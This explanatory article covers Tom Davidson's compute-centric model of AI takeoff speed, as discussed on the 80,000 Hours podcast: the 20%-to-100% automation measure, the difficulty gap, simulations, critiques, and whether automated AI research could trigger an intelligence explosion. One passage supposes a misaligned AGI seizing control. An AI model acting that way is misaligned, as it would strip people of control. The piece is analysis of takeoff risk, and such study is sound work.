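# Tom Davidson on the 80,000 Hours Podcast on how quickly AI could transform the world

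## The interview and the question it asks

Tom Davidson studies how fast artificial intelligence could change the economy and society. On 5 May 2023, the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, released episode 150, a three-hour interview with him by Luisa Rodriguez, one of the hosts. Much of the conversation concerns his forecast of how long AI will need to go from being able to take over a fifth of the world's cognitive work to being able to take over all of it. His median guess is about three years.

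Rob Wiblin, then head of research at 80,000 Hours, introduces the episode. He regrets that the show had released only two episodes on AI in the previous six months, blames the long lag between planning and releasing an episode, and promises more soon. OpenAI had released its language model GPT-4 in March, and both speakers mention it repeatedly. Rodriguez had asked GPT-4 how it could help make the podcast and found its suggestions uncomfortably close to her own job. The conversation starts with Davidson's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover, moves to economic growth, and reaches the forecast after more than an hour.

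Davidson studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, taught science at a comprehensive school in East London, then worked as a data scientist for an education startup. By 2023 he was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he mainly researched when AI might transform the world. He now works at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

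The forecast comes from a long report that was still a draft when Rodriguez interviewed Davidson. He had announced it on 23 January 2023 in a forum post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. In March he presented it at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and GovAI's event page, *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, links to a recording. Ben Garfinkel, the centre's acting director and an established sceptic, hosted the talk. A piece by Garfinkel was one of two that, in 2020, had left Davidson rather disillusioned with the classic case for AI risk. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, published the report's summary on 27 June, seven weeks after the interview, as Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*.

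### Bio Anchors and the measure of compute

Davidson built on an earlier Open Philanthropy report, and both use the terms "training run" and "FLOP". A training run is the single large computation that produces an AI model. In a language model's training run, the model repeatedly guesses the next word of a text and is slightly adjusted along the way. The computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that some of the biggest language models of the day had taken about 10^24 FLOP to train, or a million million million million operations.

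The earlier report, known as Bio Anchors, is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* by Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra (2020). It runs to more than 200 pages, according to a guide by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Cotra tried to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Nobody knew how much computation such a system would take, so she used biology as a guide. According to Holden Karnofsky's lay summary in *Forecasting transformative AI*, the most heavily weighted estimates assume a model about ten times the size of a human brain, which learns by trial and error from tasks that may take days, weeks or months per attempt. A much higher estimate assumes that developers would need about as much computation as all animals in history have performed.

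At the prices of the time, a brain-sized training run would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's wealth. Cotra projected how computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and AI companies' budgets would grow, then estimated when a developer could afford the run. The result was a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Karnofsky reports that technical reviewers most disputed the attempt to estimate how much computing it takes to learn a task.

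Davidson's forecasting target is a little more demanding than Cotra's. It is AGI, artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He took his estimate of the computation needed from Bio Anchors, and his median for AGI is 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020, a million million times the largest runs he had mentioned. (He told Rodriguez that he now thought this too high, largely because of GPT-4.)

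Davidson added feedback from AI that falls well short of AGI. Such AI can already earn money, which pays for larger training runs, and it can do part of the work of improving chips and algorithms. Using the same distribution over what AGI requires, he gets a median date of 2043, compared with 2053 for Bio Anchors. Part of the difference comes from larger budgets and from the possibility of getting more out of a weaker model by giving it more computing time.

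Both reports also need a way to measure better algorithms and more computation on one scale. Davidson uses effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to those of 2020. If a developer uses twice as much computation as last year and its algorithms are twice as good, its effective compute is four times as large. This definition rests on the substantial assumption that some amount of computation, however vast, would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, given a few years to adapt them, and that every later discovery only reduces the amount needed. A reader who thinks AGI needs a wholly different kind of idea will reject this assumption and has little reason to accept the forecast.

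### What takeoff speed measures

People have used "takeoff" to mean several different things in arguments about AI. In the interview, Davidson first describes takeoff speed roughly, as how quickly AI systems improve as they approach and pass human-level intelligence. In a fast takeoff, AI might go from the level of a mouse to well beyond the cleverest human in three months, while in a slow one this might take decades. For his forecast, he defines takeoff speed more precisely as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them, so a smaller number means a faster takeoff.

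How long takeoff will last is a different question from when AGI will arrive. One person may expect AGI in 2030 and another in 2060, and both may think takeoff will last three years. But the two affect each other. If the computation that AGI requires is fixed, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner, because AI that can do a fifth of the work must appear at a lower level of effective compute, and so speeds up research for longer.

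In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the term for a later stage, the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Davidson expects that stage to take less than a year unless people deliberately slow it down. He focuses on the stage before it because he thinks the disagreement there is more important.

The most important distinction for reading the forecast is between what AI could do and what people actually use it for. The full *Takeoff speeds report* calls the first "capabilities takeoff" and the second "impact takeoff", and the three years refer to capabilities. Davidson told Rodriguez that he expects long delays before AI is used in regulated industries and in those that deal with the public, shorter ones in manufacturing and logistics, and the shortest in AI research, where the people who build the tools would also use them. Impact can also arrive faster than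 capability. In his extreme case, regulation keeps AI out of the economy almost entirely until a misaligned AGI, one whose goals differ from those of its makers, seizes control, and all the impact comes at once.

Economists would probably prefer to measure impact, since it shows up in statistics. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had proposed one such measure, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson grants that impact is probably more important, but he forecasts capabilities because fewer things influence them and because growth figures may not change until dangerous systems already exist. Those reasons are fair, but they mean his headline number is a forecast of capabilities, which are easier to predict than impact.

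Davidson cares about the speed of takeoff mainly because it affects how much time people have to react. In a fast takeoff, less time passes between the first clear evidence of danger and the point at which nobody can do anything about it. Safety researchers also have less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous. Competitors have less time to catch up, which makes it more likely that one company or country ends up with a decisive lead.

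### Twenty per cent of what?

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. The definition covers far more than office work. It includes a plumber looking at a leak, listening to the pipes and deciding from one second to the next what to do with the wrench, and excludes only the movement of the hands. Rodriguez tests the definition with two examples. Driving counts, because giving a computer control of the wheel and pedals is trivial and the hard part is deciding what the car should do. Carrying boxes during a house move does not count, though planning the order in which to carry them does.

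The words "readily automate" add two conditions. AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to software and workflows, and could finish them within a year by making them a priority. Automating the task also requires enough computing capacity to replace everyone who does it. In the *Takeoff speeds report*'s example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI has automated the task only when it can write more than a billion comparable ones. Davidson mostly ignores what the AI would cost to run. He estimates that one could already rent roughly a human brain's worth of computing power for about $10 an hour.

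To calculate the percentages, Davidson weights each task by the money people earned doing it in 2020, as a share of all the money people earned that year. A simple count of tasks would give proofreading and driving the same weight. In the interview, he supposes that the world's drivers earn $2 trillion a year. World GDP is about $100 trillion, so fully automating driving would count as 2%.

This calculation does not quite match the report. In the interview Davidson divides by world GDP, but the written definition divides by earnings, which are only about half of GDP. By that definition, the same drivers would account for about 4%. At the threshold, where 20% of cognitive work is automated, Davidson values that work at roughly $10 trillion a year, a fifth of the $50 trillion or so that workers receive. Dividing by GDP, as in the interview, would give $20 trillion. The forecast uses the $10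 trillion figure, which Davidson says is a bit high because many of the tasks also involve some physical labour.

The choice of 2020 is arbitrary, but there is a reason to fix some year. When a machine takes over a task, the task usually becomes cheap, and its share of the economy shrinks. Davidson compares this to agriculture, which around 1500 employed almost everyone and made up nearly all of the economy. He puts its share today at under 5%, because farmers became so good at producing food with little labour. Someone who measured the mechanisation of farming by agriculture's current share of GDP would conclude that very little had happened. It would be the same mistake to conclude that AI does hardly anything because people now pay little for automated work.

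Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary too. A single success such as self-driving vehicles could account for most of a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. A more awkward problem is that nobody can easily tell when AI has reached 20%, because, as Davidson concedes, his measure has no straightforward counterpart in existing statistics. In the report, he inferred from the size of the AI market that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. In the same year, he told Rodriguez that 10%, more than ten times the report's figure, seemed plausible immediately or within a year, with some work on applying GPT-4.

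### Reception

The most widely accessible account of the report came from the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten on 20 June 2023. He offered the essay as penance for having called this kind of scenario a "slow takeoff". A continuous change can still be steep, he argued, like the slope of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but is a terrible place to ski. His summary is less precise than the report when it refers to AI that can do 20% of jobs, because Davidson counts tasks. Automating a fifth of tasks, spread across every occupation, would be very different from eliminating one occupation in five.

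Alexander trusted the takeoff estimate more than the date. He suspected that forecasters with dozens of adjustable inputs tend to revise them until the result matches prevailing opinion, and AGI in 2043 matched it fairly well. The estimate of three years from 20% to 100% was harder to explain that way, because there was no prevailing opinion to match. He also tried the interactive version of the model in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, where readers can enter their own assumptions. Most changes moved the date of AGI without removing the sharp acceleration before it, but the model's "conservative" settings did remove it.

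His suspicion about the dates has held up. In February 2026 he revisited both forecasts in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concluded that the 2050s no longer seemed plausible and that even 2043 looked late. The largest error was about algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%.

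## How the model arrives at about three years

Davidson estimates the length of takeoff by dividing the difficulty gap by the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run, with both measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The difficulty gap is how many times more effective compute a developer needs to train AGI than to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. A gap of 1,000 is three orders of magnitude, so a developer whose effective compute grows tenfold every year crosses it in three years.

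Davidson's slide deck, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, has the shortest version of the calculation. Crossing a gap of about 3.5 orders of magnitude at 1.3 orders of magnitude a year takes roughly three years. In his aggressive case, the gap is 1 and the speed is 2 a year, so crossing it takes six months. In his conservative case, the gap is 8 and the speed is 0.5 a year, so it takes 16 years. The gap is less certain than the speed, since it varies eightfold between those cases while the speed varies fourfold.

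### The difficulty gap

In the report, Davidson's best guess is that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20% of tasks, though he considers anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. He gave 80,000 Hours a lower figure, 3,000 times, with a range of 10 to a million. He thinks all the evidence on this question is limited.

Some of the evidence for the size of the gap comes from brains. According to Davidson, a person with a 10% bigger brain scores about 5 IQ points higher on average. Making a brain ten times bigger would take about 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add some 120 points, and he thinks that is enough to cross the gap. A language model with ten times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) also needs about ten times as much data, so training it takes 100 times as much compute. That suggests a 100-fold gap in compute.

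A comparison with chimpanzees suggests an even smaller gap. Their brains are about a third the size of ours, and perhaps they couldn't do as much as 20% of human cognitive tasks even if evolution had shaped them for it. If so, a model three times the size, trained with ten times the compute, might be enough to go from 20% to 100%. In his forum post, Davidson adds that AI may gain more from size than brains do, because a model three times as large normally trains on three times as much data, whereas humans have at most about twice as long to learn as chimpanzees.

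These comparisons are weak. The IQ argument depends on extrapolating from differences of around 10% to a factor of ten, which Davidson admits is heroic. Both arguments also rely on a single scale of intelligence, on which a bigger brain is better at everything, but AI's abilities are far more uneven. Language models learn from text, so they write emails and newspaper articles well, but that text includes few examples of someone planning the layout of a factory floor. Some of what factory workers know has never been written down.

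Tasks also differ in how much reliability they require. An assistant that gets 99% of its drafts right is useful because someone can check them, but a driver that is 99% reliable is worthless. AI could therefore do many tasks long before it could do the rest. Farming is a precedent, since machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700 without coming close to doing all of them.

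Language models suggest a larger gap than brains do. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that going from 20% to 100% might take two more improvements of that size, or about 90,000 times as much compute (five orders of magnitude). Some language benchmarks also seemed likely to take 10,000 times less compute to solve than others, and jobs differ from one another more than benchmarks do. The gap would be wider still if ten-second training problems were enough for the first 20% of tasks but the last tasks required problems that take a month, since that difference alone would account for about five orders of magnitude.

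Another argument for a small gap is that the tasks within a job are hard to separate. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he couldn't easily hand GPT-4 a fifth of his own work. When offices moved from paper records to computers, they spent decades rearranging the work so that a fairly dumb machine could do part of it. If AGI is ten years away, organisations won't have time to do that for AI. AI would have to understand most of a job before it could take over 20% of it, and by then it might be close to doing the whole job. This argument gets weaker the longer AGI takes, because organisations have more time to rearrange work for limited systems.

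Davidson chose a gap of 10,000 as a compromise. He thinks a gap below about 100 fits badly with how uneven AI is and how slowly it improves as compute grows, and one much above 100,000 with the evidence from brains.

### The speed of crossing it

Effective compute in the largest training run is the money spent on computing, multiplied by the amount of computing each dollar buys and by the efficiency of the algorithms. In the interview, Davidson said that spending on the largest runs had roughly tripled every year for a decade, that the price of computing halved every two and a half years, and that, as algorithms improved, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance at classifying images halved every 15 months. He put the combined growth at tenfold a year.

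The three rates he quoted multiply to about seven, not ten. The slides' tenfold figure assumes that algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year. After the interview, Davidson added a correction to the transcript saying that the tenfold figure was for AI as a whole over the previous ten years, and that effective compute for large language models had recently grown about sixfold a year. Without any further acceleration, crossing a 3,000-fold gap would take three and a half years at tenfold growth and four and a half at sixfold.

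Past growth may not continue, however. A company that has always used a small share of the world's chips can quickly use ten times as many, but once it uses a large share it has to wait for factories to make more. Davidson's worked example shows how much this matters. It leaves out any help from AI and starts with a gap of four orders of magnitude:

- The largest training run takes a share of the world's AI chips ten times as large as before, which covers one order of magnitude.
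- The other three come from the world buying more chips, chips getting better and algorithms improving. Together these add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so they take about eight years.

The larger share adds no time because it grows during the same eight years. If the gap were only 100, it would cover half the distance, and takeoff would last two or three years.

In the example, algorithms improve by about 31% a year. If they instead improved throughout takeoff by the 200% a year that Scott Alexander later reported, the speed would rise from 0.4 to about 0.7 and the eight years would shrink to about four.

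The Full Takeoff Model, the simulation Epoch AI coded for the report, handles investment in more detail. It includes bottlenecks such as the delay between designing a better chip and manufacturing it, and these bottlenecks lengthen the time in the example to about 12 years. Davidson then lets AI do part of the research and raise economic output, which cuts the time to about five years.

### From five years to three

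The five-year figure comes from a single run with Davidson's best guess for every input. To allow for uncertainty, he and Epoch ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random between a conservative and an aggressive value. The median takeoff was 2.9 years.

The median takeoff fell below five years partly because some combinations of inputs are impossible. If AGI were fairly easy to train and the gap were huge, AI that can do 20% of tasks should already exist, but it doesn't. Removing such cases lowers the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000 and the median takeoff to about four years. The rest of the reduction arises because AI research may be easier to automate than other work, in which case it would already have sped up by the time AI could do 20% of tasks across the whole economy.

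Davidson then adjusted the results by eye to get his own probabilities. The table gives both, along with a second set of simulations in which AGI is easier to train. In each row, takeoff has a one in ten chance of being shorter than the first figure and the same chance of being longer than the last.

| Years from 20% to 100% | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulations | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
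| Davidson's own estimate | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Simulations with easier AGI | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |

Davidson's own range is wider than the model's at both ends. He gave about ten percentage points more probability to a takeoff of under a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that the model cannot represent. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30% overall, because the model leaves out the time people need to put AI to use, move to other work and gather data. The two adjustments roughly cancel out at the median. Neither accounts for an unusually large effort to slow down because of the risks.

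Davidson also looked backwards from full automation. Five years before it, the efficiency of algorithms doubles every 2.4 years in the median simulation. Two years before, it doubles every 1.2 years, and one year before, about every ten weeks.

The 10,000 runs measure how much the answer changes when Davidson's inputs vary within the limits he chose, but they don't test whether the model itself is right. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues find that the model's output depends mostly on uncertain assumptions about how fast and how far AI can automate research, and that no one has systematically and independently replicated the model.

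### Why early AGI implies a fast takeoff

In the simulations, takeoff is faster when AGI is easier to train. One reason is that AI that can do 20% of tasks comes somewhere between today's AI and AGI, so the gap between it and AGI must be smaller than the gap between today's AI and AGI. If AGI needs only 1,000 times more effective compute than the best current system, it must need less than 1,000 times more than AI that can do 20% of tasks.

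The other reason is money. If AI reaches 20% with a training run that costs $1 billion, investors could soon pay for one 10 or 100 times as large, and there would be plenty of chips to run it on. If reaching 20% instead took $100 billion and most of Amazon's chips, spending could not grow nearly as fast. Davidson estimated that the largest run's share of the world's computing could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but that by 2030 only a factor of 10 to 100 would remain.

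This makes his assumption about AGI especially important. By the time of the interview, he thought his median of 10^36 FLOP was too high, but he didn't give Rodriguez a replacement. The report includes a rerun with a median of about 10^31 FLOP, which moves the median date for AGI from 2043 to about 2034 and shortens the median takeoff to 1.7 years. With that lower requirement, his own probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year rises from about 25% to about 40%.

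At the other extreme, Davidson found it hard to make the model produce a takeoff longer than ten years unless AGI needed at least 10^38 FLOP. In reality, takeoff could be slow for other reasons. For example, progress could stall if good training data ran out after AI had learned the easier tasks, even if AGI required only a modest amount of compute.

### Testing the premises

Nobody can directly test the premise that enough compute would have produced AGI with 2020 algorithms, because the necessary computer doesn't exist. The success of later models supports the premise only indirectly, since their developers changed the training methods as well as adding compute.

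Davidson also assumes that AI improves continuously as compute and research increase. He gives little weight to a counterargument from human evolution. Our ancestors' abilities improved very slowly for most of a million years, then progress accelerated enormously once humans could do science and pass on what they learned, and AI might cross a similar threshold. Davidson replies that evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability. He compares the jump to the one in COVID vaccine production: people made very few before 2020 because they had no reason to, and then made a great many. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every new system useful, so they should notice its abilities as they emerge.

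Davidson conceded to Rodriguez that this reply has a weakness. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to predict the next word in internet text, which is very different from advancing science. If developers redirected that much ability towards research, progress might jump. In his forum post, Davidson gives a probability of about 6% to a substantial discontinuity around the human level, meaning a sudden jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

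Another reason to expect a slow takeoff is that AI took decades to go from the level of weak human players to that of the best in chess, Go and draughts. Davidson answers that much of this range consists of amateurs, whereas the economy pays professionals. He adds that investment in game-playing programs grew slowly and that AI did not speed up the research. These replies are reasonable, but he still thinks it is very important to investigate the question further.

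The most detailed case for longer timelines is Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023), which Kannegieter posted with Davidson's encouragement. It accepts that AI, investment and research reinforce one another, and gives five reasons why the process may take longer:

- **Data.** The model has no term for the quality of training data. AI-generated text may pollute the internet, and lawsuits or publishers may put good sources out of reach.
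- **Common sense.** Models of the time coped badly with unfamiliar situations. On one set of abstract puzzles GPT-4 scored 33% and humans 91%.
- **Economic growth.** A firm may replace a worker with AI that does the job slightly worse but costs much less. Output then rises by less than Davidson assumes, leaving less money for research.
- **Duplicated research.** Rival companies and countries repeat one another's work, so extra researchers add less than he expects.
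- **Taiwan.** A Chinese invasion could stop production of the most advanced chips and cost about 20 months.

Only the argument about duplication includes a run of the model. Davidson raises research effort to the power of 0.7, so doubling it increases progress by about 62%. Kannegieter cites estimates of 0.02 to 0.13 for machine learning. With a power of 0.1, doubling the effort increases progress by only 7%, and full automation moves from 2040 to 2045 under the best-guess settings. One commenter found that the delay was only two years with aggressive settings. Another objected that an AI assistant that makes every researcher twice as fast shouldn't incur the same penalty as doubling the number of researchers.

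Davidson agreed with much of the review. Replying to Kannegieter, he called his own assumptions about GDP unrealistic, but thought the share of GDP invested in AI mattered more than total GDP. He accepted that new algorithms might be necessary, though he expected many of the failures of common sense to shrink as models grew. On duplication, he pointed out that a growing field usually has to hire weaker researchers, whereas an extra copy of an AI is as good as the first.

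Later results have weakened the common-sense argument most. Sarma and colleagues report that the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many academic subjects, rose from about 8% to 37% by early 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The criticism about data still applies to the model, since Davidson himself lists the absence of data as a limitation. But Kannegieter's review is mostly about when AGI arrives. For example, a war over Taiwan before AI reached 20% would delay takeoff without necessarily making it longer.

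Davidson's decision to ignore delays affects the three-year estimate more directly. In his model, AI starts doing a task as soon as it is able to, and the workers it replaces move to other tasks at once. If delays in AI research and chip production turn out longer than he expects, AI will speed up its own development later than the model predicts, and takeoff will last longer.

### Has AI reached 20%?

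By late 2026 it was plausible that AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, but no published statistic measures this. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) provides relevant evidence. It tested AI agents on real paid freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

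That rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months does not measure AI's share of all cognitive work, because the index covers only freelance projects done on a computer, a much narrower range of work than Davidson's measure. But an agent can fail a whole project because of one bad part, and Davidson would still count the parts it did well. If work like these projects accounted for half of all cognitive earnings, and AI could do 41% of it, that alone would be about 20% of the total.

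Even then, the index does not test whether there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the work, as Davidson's threshold requires.

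## What happens when AI does AI research

Davidson expects AI to take over much of AI research before it takes over much of any other field. He told 80,000 Hours that by the time AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks across the economy, it may already be able to do 40% or 50% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, which includes work on chips as well as algorithms.

He has several reasons for expecting this. AI researchers understand their own work better than other people's, and they can use a rough tool without polishing it for customers. Much of the work is writing code, which language models have seen in enormous quantities. Some research engineers also earn more than $500,000 a year, so doubling their output is worth far more than doubling that of most other workers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Davidson co-wrote,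 adds that AI research has many clear measures of success and that AI companies have unmatched data on how they do that research.

In an extreme case, the first 20% of tasks might include all of AI research. Davidson thinks developers could then carry out a training run with 100 times as much effective compute within a few months, so even a large difficulty gap would not make takeoff slow.

### How much automation speeds up research

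Davidson's report uses a model from economics to estimate the effect of automation. If AI takes over half the tasks in a research project, the people who used to do them move to the other half, so every remaining task gets twice as much human work. If AI does its half at least as fast as people would, total output doubles. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x).

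AI could also do much more than keep up, since developers can run many copies of it. How much this helps depends on whether plenty of work on one task can make up for too little on another. If a laboratory had unlimited programming but the same few people choosing experiments, that choosing would soon limit its progress. Davidson describes the strength of this bottleneck with a number, ρ. With unlimited AI on the automated tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x) raised to the power 1 − 1/ρ. His best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the power 3, so the maximum is the cube of the minimum.

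| Share of tasks automated | Output multiplied by at least | Output multiplied by at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 |

The maximum is much less certain than the minimum, because Davidson bases ρ on evidence that he calls only weakly relevant. The minimum depends on people moving to the remaining tasks. Davidson thinks they will in AI research, because programmers whose coding assistants write the routine functions will work on the rest, and good chip designers are in too much demand to be laid off.

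Progress also speeds up by less than research output does, because some of the extra work duplicates other work and faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that, after including these effects in a growth model, he expected algorithms and chips to improve two to three times as fast, on average, between the 20% and 100% thresholds.

He illustrated this with his earlier figure of tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. About a factor of three came from spending, and another three from better chips and algorithms. If automation raised the second factor to ten, effective compute would grow an average of 30-fold a year. Crossing his 3,000-fold gap would then take a little under two and a half years instead of three and a half. Growth would vary a lot around that average, since research would be fastest near the end, when people had only the last few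 tasks left to do.

### From AGI to superhuman AI

Davidson expects AI to go from human level to far beyond it within a year, mainly because so many AI researchers would suddenly be available. Training an AI takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained AGI could use the same chips to run about 100 million copies.

Davidson's report gives a much larger number, about 10 trillion. The difference probably comes from how hard AGI is to train. A training run of 10^36 FLOP that lasts about four months uses 10^29 FLOP a second. If one AGI needs 10^16 FLOP a second to run, the same chips can run 10^13 copies, or 10 trillion. A run of 10^31 FLOP, which the report uses when it reruns the numbers with easier AGI, would leave enough chips for 100 million copies. A run of 10^28 FLOP would leave enough for only 100,000, and Davidson concedes that below this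 level there may be too few copies to speed up research much.

Chan and colleagues reach a similar number by a different method. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and that an AI needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. That would be enough to do the work of about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than 2026 models. If it cost 100 times as much, the number would fall to 200,000, still far more than the thousands of researchers such companies employ.

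According to Davidson, human work alone was doubling the efficiency of AI software about once a year. AGI would increase the labour more than tenfold, and its copies would need no sleep and might think much faster than people. He therefore expects the first doubling after AGI to take a month or less, which means progress at least twelve times as fast. That would require about 35 times as much research effort, because he assumes that some work would be duplicated and that ten times the effort would make progress only five times as fast. A factor of 35 isn't hard to reach with 100 million copies, provided they have enough computing power left for experiments.

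He also expects the supply of chips to be growing quickly by then, because earlier AI will have helped to design and manufacture them. But new chips and factories take time, so his argument about the first months after AGI depends mostly on software.

### When progress keeps accelerating

A large one-off increase in research effort would speed up progress for a while. It would not necessarily start a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving its own software faster and faster without more or better chips. That depends on whether AI's productivity grows faster than discoveries become harder to find.

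The returns to research effort, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Once software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers share it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

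When r is exactly 1, both the work and the workforce double, and every doubling takes the same time. When r is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, so AI keeps improving but more and more slowly, and the tenth doubling takes almost five times as long as the first.

Davidson's 2023 report estimated r at about 1.25, which would make each doubling take 0.87 times as long as the one before. That estimate may be too high, because the data come from years when developers were also using more and more compute, and some of the progress credited to research may have come from bigger computers. But Davidson also deliberately assumed slow software progress, with efficiency doubling only every two and a half years, which lowers the estimate.

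In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) revisited the question using data from several areas of machine learning and computer science. They found that software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown, which in their model is enough for an explosion.

The best-known later estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Across three areas of AI research, their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three the plausible range extends well below 1. They measured research effort by counting people who had published in each area, which can miss contributors from neighbouring fields. They conclude that someone should run experiments to reduce this uncertainty.

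Chan and colleagues use the average of those estimates to estimate how fast an explosion might be. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last and that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

That calculation is sensitive to how much progress speeds up when the number of researchers doubles. Chan and colleagues assume that it becomes about 2.6 times as fast, while Davidson assumed only 1.6 times in 2023. With his assumption and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about two years and eight months. Progress would still accelerate because r is above 1, but people would have over a year longer to react.

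### What could slow it or stop it

Diminishing returns are already part of r, so the harder objections concern things the simple model leaves out. The most serious is limited compute. Researchers have to run experiments to discover better algorithms, and adding a million AI researchers does not by itself add computers for those experiments.

Economists can represent this with the same kind of formula that Davidson uses for automation, treating labour and compute as two inputs that only partly replace each other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which ρ is −0.2 and even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about 30 times as fast. That would still be a year's progress in about 12 days. But the cap on the speed-up depends heavily on ρ. If labour and compute count equally, −0.2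 gives a cap of 32, while the −0.5 that Davidson chose for tasks still done by people would give a cap of 4.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments as software improves. This holds if small experiments remain informative. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, better algorithms don't allow more of them, because the models grow as fast as efficiency improves. Chan and colleagues accept that the limited data would then rule out a software intelligence explosion. They consider it unclear whether experiments have to grow like this, since researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones.

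A related problem is that some algorithms only help at scale. An automated researcher with a small budget for experiments might test such an algorithm, see little benefit and drop it. Two examples are the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and mixture of experts, in which only part of a model works on each input. Davidson discusses both with his colleague James Tillman in the Forethought podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (November 2026).

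Davidson concedes in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that the estimate of r should be halved if algorithms would have improved only half as fast with constant training compute. He says this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion. Halving Ho and Whitfill's central estimates gives 0.6 to 0.95, so all three would fall below 1. The evidence for an explosion therefore depends on how much of past progress came from growing compute, and AI companies hold most of the data that would show this.

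Training time is also an obstacle, because a frontier training run can last three months or more and a new generation of AI can't help with research until it has been trained. Eth and Davidson answer that more efficient training can shorten the runs. Developers can also repeatedly improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. But if they use an efficiency gain to finish a run sooner, they can't also use it to make the model better. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these workarounds can achieve.

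Davidson has written most about data. One common objection is that AI has depended on exponentially growing amounts of training data, which can't continue. He replies that software progress means getting the same abilities from less data as well as less compute, so an explosion doesn't require the amount of data to grow. He takes two other problems more seriously:

- **Data better than people can produce.** Companies currently pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create better examples itself, which costs more computing time.
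- **New techniques with no textbooks.** AI has learned today's methods from millions of articles and programs written by people. When it invents a new method, nobody will have written anything about it, and AI may understand its own invention less well than the method it replaced.

He expects both to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. If every step takes 50% longer, each can still take less time than the one before. This is right as long as that percentage stays about the same. If good examples become harder to check as AI gets further beyond human ability, the percentage will grow with every step, and the delay could cancel out the acceleration.

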